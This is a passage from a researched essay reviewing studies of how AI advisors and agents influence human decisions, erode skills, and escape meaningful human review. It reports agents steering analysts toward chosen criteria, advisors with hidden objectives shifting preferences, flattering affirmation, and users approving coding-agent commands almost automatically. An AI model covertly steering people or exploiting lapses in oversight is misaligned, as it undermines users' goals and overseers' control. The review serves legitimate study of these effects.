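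The gap between 61% and 82% is about ten analysts at most. Four coin flips can land in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts for each combination. Even if the leans had no effect, a rule that picked the most common recommendation in each group of three would be right about 76% of the time, because it had so few cases to fit. A simpler rule, or one tested on analysts it had not seen, would benefit less from this, so 82% would be more impressive.

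There is still good reason to believe in the indirect effect, because the leans changed the analytical choices, those choices moved the estimate by several points, and the target was only 3 to 4%. The 82% figure for how often this changed the recommendation is less well supported than the 72 points, which the registered test supports.

### Whose judgement the analysts thought it was

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

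An analyst who explains why she used yield per dollar without mentioning the agent isn't necessarily deceiving herself. She will normally give the reason for using it, not say who suggested it, and she might not have mentioned a textbook either if she had found the same argument there. But her readers will then take the justification as evidence of independent judgement, which in most cases it isn't.

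The trial can't show whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Analysts would repeat an argument if it convinced them, but also if they just needed something to write in the box.

People misjudged what had influenced them long before AI agents existed. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

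Expertise did not visibly protect Anthropic's analysts either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that how far they followed the agent did not reliably vary with their research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and beginners.

### Faster work with fewer errors

In other respects, the analysts who used the agent did better work. The researchers recruited 61 people, of whom 11 chose to do the task without AI. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent.

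These percentages are about six of 11 analyses and three of 50. The people who did the 11 also chose to be in that group, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or in how much effort they wanted to make. The difference in errors is so large that the agent probably prevented some, but this comparison is much weaker than the randomised one between leans.

Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a less favourable pattern when 20 professionals took a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. People who delegated more of the work got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and check the agent's work. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegation caused the errors. But it suggests that the low error rate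 in Anthropic's trial may partly reflect its entry test, since every analyst knew enough to notice an obvious mistake.

Fewer errors would not give the analyst any more say in the criterion. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will miss the agent's preference for one option, because neither option is a mistake. A company that tracked speed and error rates would see good reasons to use the agent more, but would not learn who was choosing its criteria.

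### How far the result generalises

The agent took sides because the researchers told it to. Ordinary agents get no such instruction, but they still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside the trial, then, it would nearly always favor the same side. If many teams used the same agent, their findings would agree, and a board could mistake this for independent confirmation.

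These runs don't show how hard an agent would push if left to itself. It might volunteer the alternatives, or it might write the code with its usual measure without mentioning that there was a choice, which would give the analyst even less to object to.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the industry. Someone who had worked with farming cooperatives for ten years would probably have firmer views on whether a smallholding should count as much as an estate. The researchers also compared AI agents that leaned in different directions, but didn't compare an AI agent with a human colleague arguing the same case. A confident colleague who spoke first might have had much the same influence.

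The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This gives weaker protection than early registration against trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. That is a minor worry for the 72-point result, which is a simple difference between randomised groups and too large to have come from a convenient choice of method. Anthropic also makes the agent it tested. This is more of a concern for the comparison of speed and errors than for the main result, which does not make the agent look good.

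### Dividing £97 with a charity

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

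People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment does not rule out that AI advice makes people less generous, because the results are compatible with anything from a slight rise in giving to a fall of about £10 compared with no advice.

Everyone who received advice had named a provisional amount beforehand. That first amount accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had not taken a position before the agent spoke.

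The AI also put very little pressure on people. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. The human advisors came from the same population as the people they advised, so their suggestions were naturally similar. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model's suggestions were similar because it accommodated whoever it was talking to.

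The model's preferences in isolation were a poor guide to its advice, since they would have led an experimenter to expect it to urge people to give everything away. The same caution applies to the 91% of runs in which Anthropic's agent made the same five choices by itself, although an agent has little to accommodate when the analyst has no opinion.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment varied which option the AI favored, while Maier and colleagues' varied whether people had an advisor and what kind. The donation result shows that an agreeable AI advisor made no clear difference to average giving, but not what would have happened if the AI had urged half the participants to give everything and the other half to keep everything.

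### When a chatbot gives moral advice

In a 2023 study using hypothetical dilemmas, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them whether it was right to do so. People's judgements moved toward the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

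Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Margarita Leib and colleagues in which people had a financial reason to cheat. Advice promoting dishonesty made them more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. The team found no matching effect for advice promoting honesty. Advice seems to have worked where it gave people permission to do something they were already tempted to do.

That result fits experiments from the 1990s on self-serving reasoning, which found that when more than one definition of fairness is available, people tend to adopt the one that benefits them. When a criterion is vague, the person's self-interest can therefore shape the decision as easily as the AI's leanings can. Maier and colleagues suspected that a flattering chatbot would readily supply self-serving justifications, but their experiment found no clear drop in giving.

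Other experiments give mixed results on whether it matters if advice comes from a person or an AI. Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. In a 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues, the source of advice changed how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour but not whether others would pay to punish it. Most of this research used one-way messages, so it shows little about an advisor that can respond to objections.

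Nonalgorithmic reports that in an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, conversations with advisors that had a hidden objective shifted people's preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and up to 20 in emotional ones, such as handling a fight with a close friend. The researchers had designed one option in each scenario to be the best, so the advisors may have misled participants about what would work without changing what they wanted.

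### What separates the choices that move

Real stakes do not seem to be enough to protect a person's preference. The donation and dishonesty experiments both involved real money, and although the donation experiment found no clear change, advice did change what people did in the dishonesty experiment. Having a view beforehand isn't enough either, since analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the agent disagreed.

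Whether the advisor takes a side seems to matter more. People's preferences shifted in experiments where researchers made the advice favor one side, but did not clearly shift when the AI mostly endorsed what people had already planned. However, these experiments also differ in their stakes, subject matter and the kind of answer they asked for. Isolating the effect of the advisor's stance would require a donation experiment that assigns the stance at random.

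It probably also matters how directly a person's values settle the question. Most people know roughly what £30 is worth to them and how they feel about giving it away. An analyst may care a great deal about helping farmers but have no opinion on whether to count yield per hectare or per dollar, so an argument can persuade her to use either measure without contradicting anything she believes.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) gives some support to this distinction. In the study, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, and the two ratings agreed only moderately. A researcher's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale for one to be confident that the change wasn't just noise. But the weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and the other criteria did not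 detectably change.

With 63 people, the study could have missed small changes in those weights. But if people's priorities are usually steadier than the judgements they base on them, a machine can strongly influence a decision without changing what anyone cares about, by determining how their values apply to the case. That would explain most of what happened to the analysts. An hour with an agent is too short to show whether years of accepting its measures would change their priorities too.

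## What happens to people's own judgement when they hand over the thinking?

Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial had no view of their own when the agent stated which measure it preferred. People who take an AI system's answer in this way tend to feel surer of it, and they almost stop admitting that they don't know. It is less clear whether the habit weakens their abilities when they later work without the AI. Researchers have barely studied whether it changes people's goals.

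### From shopping lists to surrender

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the idea of cognitive offloading in 2016. Offloading usually helps. A cook with a shopping list forgets fewer ingredients and can think about the meal while she shops. The problem comes when she leaves the list at home. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies suggesting that people can do worse when they lose an aid they have relied on.

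A cook who offloads the arithmetic of a recipe still knows what she is making, and she would notice if the list called for two kilos of salt. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) argues that generative AI can supply the judgement as well as the arithmetic. People can then adopt its output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation, which the paper calls *cognitive surrender*. Unlike the cook, a person who surrenders has formed no view to compare the output with.

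Surrender also differs from automation bias, which shows up as errors. Someone who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered but made no mistake. The weight of advice can't detect this either, because it requires a first estimate, which this person never made.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions in total. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

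Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT in a window next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to ChatGPT. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

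| | Working alone | AI gives right answer | AI gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14 when the AI was wrong (Shaw and Nave's summary gives 15). The AI's influence over whether people answered correctly was about 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1 (0.71 − 0.315), although participants opened the chat for only about half the questions. People with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the AI gave more wrong answers.

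Once participants had opened the chat, they gave the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% overstates how often people abandoned their own judgement, because the AI's wrong answer was the tempting one, which many of them would have given anyway. A better measure is how much less accurate they were than people working alone. On questions where the AI was wrong, that difference was 14 points, although participants opened the chat for only about 53% of them. If the AI made no difference when people didn't open the chat, it must have lowered accuracy by about 26 points (14 / 0.53) when they did.

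Shaw and Nave infer surrender from participants' answers, without observing whether they had formed a view first. A person who consults a faulty AI and repeats its error is counted as having surrendered, and one who overrides it and answers correctly as having offloaded. By this rule, 73% of the cases in which people consulted a faulty AI were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one. Someone who reached the wrong answer of 10 cents on her own and then checked it with the AI would count as having surrendered. Experimenters could ask participants for an answer before they open the chat, but that would make them do the thinking that people skip when they surrender.

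### Deadlines and rewards

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The limit cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the AI was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill. Still, people under the time limit did far better with a correct AI than people with no limit did alone, but they got most questions wrong when the AI was faulty.

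Financial rewards and feedback made people more careful. With both, they rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither. But people working alone also did much better with rewards and feedback. As the table shows, without rewards and feedback, people using a faulty AI scored 12 points lower than they did alone. With them, they scored 19 points lower. The figures for working alone come from one question per person, so the gap may not really have widened, but there is no sign that it closed. The experiment always combined rewards with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

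### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender irrational in itself, because deferring to a system that is statistically better can be the best thing to do. Their first experiment is a good illustration. The AI was wrong about half the time, yet people with access averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those working alone. If the AI had been right on a share q of the questions and people had used it in the same way, their accuracy would have been

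31.5% + q × (71.0% − 31.5%)

People using the AI score above the 45.8% they manage without it once the AI is right on more than about 36% of these puzzles. ChatGPT made its errors because the researchers had told it to. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that turning off thought can often be a good thing, though not in high-stakes settings such as education and health care.

This defence of surrender applies only when there is a right answer and the machine is more likely to find it. It doesn't cover choosing a criterion, unless the machine is better at identifying what the client wants. Someone also has to keep checking that the machine is still better, and people who have surrendered their judgement to it are badly placed to do that.

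### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Before answering a question, a person has to decide whether she knows enough to answer it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 participants. They were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

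In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now does above many search results, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

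When there was no reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, rather than using the AI only for questions they couldn't answer.

Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In two of these, participants saw a reminder of this rule with every question. In the first of those two, participants without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, so they lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, so they lost 6 cents per question. The stakes made people consult the AI less and decline slightly more often, but declining remained rare.

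Marcoccia and colleagues used questions the AI would get wrong to rule out the explanation that people were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This only partly works, because the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. Someone who usually gets good answers from AI has some reason to believe it about the colour of a cartoon turtle. If the AI had usually been right, answering more questions would have been an improvement, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested how often people decline to answer when the AI is usually right. Newer models often got all but the hardest questions right. The experiments are good evidence that people rarely decline to answer once they have seen an AI's answer, but they can't show how often this misleads people in ordinary use.

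Saying "I don't know" may matter more when the question is about criteria than when it is about films. An analyst who admits that she doesn't know which measure of productivity the board wants has a reason to ask. None of the five experiments included such a question, but if a ready answer has the same effect there, she will be less likely to consult the board, whose goals are at stake.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

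All of these effects occurred while the AI was available. Liu and colleagues tested what happens just after people lose access to it, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with help from GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

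The first experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those who had copied answers from the AI. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The difference shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI did worse again (76% against 89%) and skipped more.

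How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping and took the final test within minutes of losing the AI. Some may have been annoyed rather than less able, and the annoyance could pass by the next day.

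Schools have a stronger reason to worry, because their students are supposed to be acquiring the skill. In a 2025 field experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. A version designed to give hints avoided much of this harm. The students sat the exam soon after practising, so this experiment too shows little about how long the effect lasts.

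*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a programming task with or without AI. The group with AI did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. With so few developers, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also tested how well people learned a new skill, and experienced programmers might not lose an old one so easily.

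These effects are harder to detect in ordinary coursework. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

The most widely reported study in this area is also one of the weakest. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most of them could not accurately quote from an essay they had just written. This fits the idea of surrender, but weaker connectivity during an easier task is not evidence of damage. The claim about lasting effects rests on a fourth session, and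 only 18 people returned for it. In that session, the people who switched from ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the loss of an established skill among 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to flag possible growths, switching it on or off according to the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after.

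The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. But they did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

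Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI. That is also below their earlier rate of 28.4%, even though AI usually raises the rate. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI's help could make up for, or something else, such as the patients or the pace of work, had made them less likely to find adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

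Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 29.7% before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors showed a significant lasting change. The results make it unlikely that the experienced doctors had a lasting decline as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

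Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore have happened because doctors looked less carefully on days without AI, rather than because they lost skill. But the Norwegian doctors all went through the three periods in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced ones also performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last period.

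A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and over 4,700 matched colonoscopies at a single centre in Japan. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes this result but points out that the study's authors included developers of the AI system.

### From lost skill to lost goals

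Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could slowly lose their influence over society as AI takes over more of its work. But 15 minutes of work on fractions is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Even if people do lose skills, showing that they lose control over their goals requires a further argument.

The argument is that people who can't evaluate a result can't tell whether it serves their aims. An analyst who can no longer read the code won't notice that it measures yield per dollar when she cares about yield per hectare. Her goal hasn't changed, but it no longer affects the outcome, because she would also approve the result if the AI leaned the other way.

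However, it often takes less skill to judge a result than to produce it. Someone who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. Offloading can also give people more time to think about their aims. A manager who no longer has to read 250 résumés could spend the afternoon working out what the job requires. But people may not spend the time this way. The analysts in Anthropic's trial finished faster with the agent but often didn't ask about alternatives.

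Losing a skill is therefore most dangerous to a person's goals when she needs that same skill to judge the result. In colonoscopy, a patient with a missed adenoma looks the same as a patient without one until cancer appears, perhaps years later. An endoscopist who can no longer spot adenomas cannot tell from the examination alone whether the AI is protecting her patients. A hospital could still find out by tracking cancer cases for ten years.

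A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises the possibility that meeting a criterion no longer serves its aim. Doctors use the adenoma detection rate as a criterion because finding adenomas usually helps to prevent cancer, their final aim. In the Japanese data, examinations without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those with AI. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a hospital could improve its detection rate while protecting its patients less well. But the study did not randomly assign patients, so those examined without AI may already have been more likely to have cancer. Even if the letter is right, the doctors still wanted to prevent cancer.

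These studies counted polyps, correct answers and skipped problems, and recorded brain activity, but none measured people's goals over time. The closest evidence is Zhang, Wang and Chen's finding that researchers' criteria for rating ideas did not detectably change over three weeks, which is too short to reveal the effects of years of delegation.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rank their criteria before they start using an AI system, randomly assigning some of them to use it for several months, and then asking everyone again with the AI switched off. Endoscopists could say how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one more cancer, and hiring managers could say how they weigh first-year performance against growth. If the two groups answered differently at the end, the AI would have changed what people want as well as what they can do. The study would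 be hard to interpret without a comparison group because people's priorities also change with experience.

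## Does human approval still decide when the machine is too fast to check?

An AI coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. The user has formal authority over each action, because the agent waits for approval. But Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When one request in a test session contained a dangerous command, people caught it only about one time in seven.

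A machine's speed affects who has control only when its decisions differ from what the person would have chosen and take effect before anyone has had time to understand them.

### The boss who approves what she can't check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how a boss can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the outcome. A boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The boss has probability E of learning what each project would bring, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. If neither knows, they choose no project.

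The subordinate's real authority is the probability that his choice goes through unchecked:

(1 − E)e

Suppose a company's AI system proposes 200 purchases a day and a manager has time to examine 20 of them, so E = 0.1. If the system's proposals are well-founded 95% of the time, e = 0.95. The system then determines 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the decisions, or 171 a day, even though the manager must approve every purchase. On the scale from 0 to 1, the system's influence is 0.855 and the manager's is 0.1.

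How much this matters depends on how often the two would choose the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same project, so the share of decisions that go against the manager's wishes is (1 − E)e(1 − α). The table shows examples with e = 0.95.

| Decisions she examines | Machine settles | Against her wishes if they agree 95% of the time | Against her wishes if they agree half the time |
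|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 47.5% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 20 of 200 | 85.5% | 4.3% | 43% |
| 20 of 2,000 | 94% | 4.7% | 47% |

The manager gains little by examining half the purchases instead of a tenth if she and the machine agree 95% of the time, but she gains a lot if they agree half the time. Even then, she may be better off with the machine. If she examines 20 of 200 purchases, she gets what she wants in about 53% of cases, whereas alone she would get through only 10%.

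The reviewer can't know how often she and the machine agree without checking some of its decisions, but 20 a day is enough if she picks them at random. After 20 working days she will have checked 400, and if the true rate of agreement is 95%, her estimate will usually be within about two percentage points of it. Checking so few gives her control over only a small share of the decisions, but she can use the estimate to decide whether to keep the machine.

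Aghion and Tirole give bosses a reason not to check too much. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the best-run firm in their model always overloads its managers somewhat. An AI system doesn't reduce its effort when someone overrules it, so this reason for checking less mostly doesn't apply to AI.

The boss also doesn't have to accept proposals she can't check. If one of the projects would lose money, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that he isn't proposing that one. This only works if she can verify the proof quickly.

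### When waiting costs more than checking

The manager with 200 purchases has too many decisions to check. A single decision can also go unchecked if it can't wait. In another version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss can go on investigating a proposal for as long as she likes, but she loses the benefit of the project in the meantime. Suppose the benefit would arrive steadily over the next T minutes, and that checking gives her a chance h per minute of finding out which option she prefers. Leaving out interest, she does best to approve without looking if

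α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T

If she and the machine agree 90% of the time, the left side is 9. With h = 0.2, she should approve at once unless the decision stays useful for more than 45 minutes. If they agree half the time, that limit falls to 5 minutes.

Drafting a contract in one second gives a machine no extra control if the contract can wait a week for approval. Speed gives it much more control when an opponent's machine is just as fast and each minute of delay does harm. People do seem to check less under time pressure; hurried pathologists, for example, relied more on AI.

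### What users of coding agents approve

Careful reviewers could also approve 97% of requests, because most requests are harmless. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

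The testers worked in a special environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline within sessions, which we would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always safe.

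Reading a request doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. For such requests, h in the model is close to zero, so even a patient user learns little by looking longer.

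Developers who say they review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, which is not clearly different. Developers who gave the agent more freedom tended to look less closely at its requests, and 69% of all respondents agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so few were collecting a sample that would show how often an agent departs from their wishes. These are the developers' own accounts, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

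Experience may make approval more automatic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From people's earliest reviews to their latest, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

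Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval better than justified trust does, partly because reviewers commented less. But better code would also draw fewer comments, and the agents received updates during 2025. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which is better evidence for habit, although experience would also teach a reviewer which agents to trust.

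### Letting the agent run and stopping it later

People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

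Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt to defend their goals. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% were to change the requirements. But when Wu and colleagues asked developers, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction.

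Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement *contingent delegation*. The subordinate starts work without asking, and the boss can stop it later at some cost. The boss does so only when her loss would exceed that cost, so the subordinate gets his way in all the smaller disagreements. A developer will halt an agent that is deleting the wrong folder, but probably not one that has chosen a slightly odd measure of success.

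People also control plans more than commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make around 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Planning here includes what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, so a person who makes these decisions has settled much of what matters before the fast work begins.

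That leaves about 30% of planning decisions with the agent. The true share could be higher, because the estimate comes from an AI classifier that reads transcripts and attributes each decision to the person or the agent. An analyst in the Greenfields trial who only agreed to the agent's measure could have looked like the decision-maker in a transcript.

### Seconds per target

Armed forces use AI *decision-support systems*, which gather information and recommend courses of action to officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that during the war against Iran, the American system Maven got targeting information to senior commanders within minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Before that war, 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

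These figures describe the whole targeting process, not how long an officer considers each target. The best-known claim about review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. The Israeli military said its analysts examined targets independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds are likely incorrect, and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

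If that is right, commanders made one of the most important choices in advance, when they set the confidence level the system had to reach. They could spend days on that choice even if each strike took minutes. But a commander who accepts a lower level also accepts that more people will be listed by mistake, and an officer who never examines individual cases is unlikely to find out who they are.

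Kahn and colleagues also tested whether future officers over-rely on AI. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference. But fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part, and a survey can't reproduce the pressure of combat. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military.

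Refusing a machine's advice can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. More time would help officers only if they used it to reach better judgements than the machine's.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included Bessent's version, and Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained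 how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

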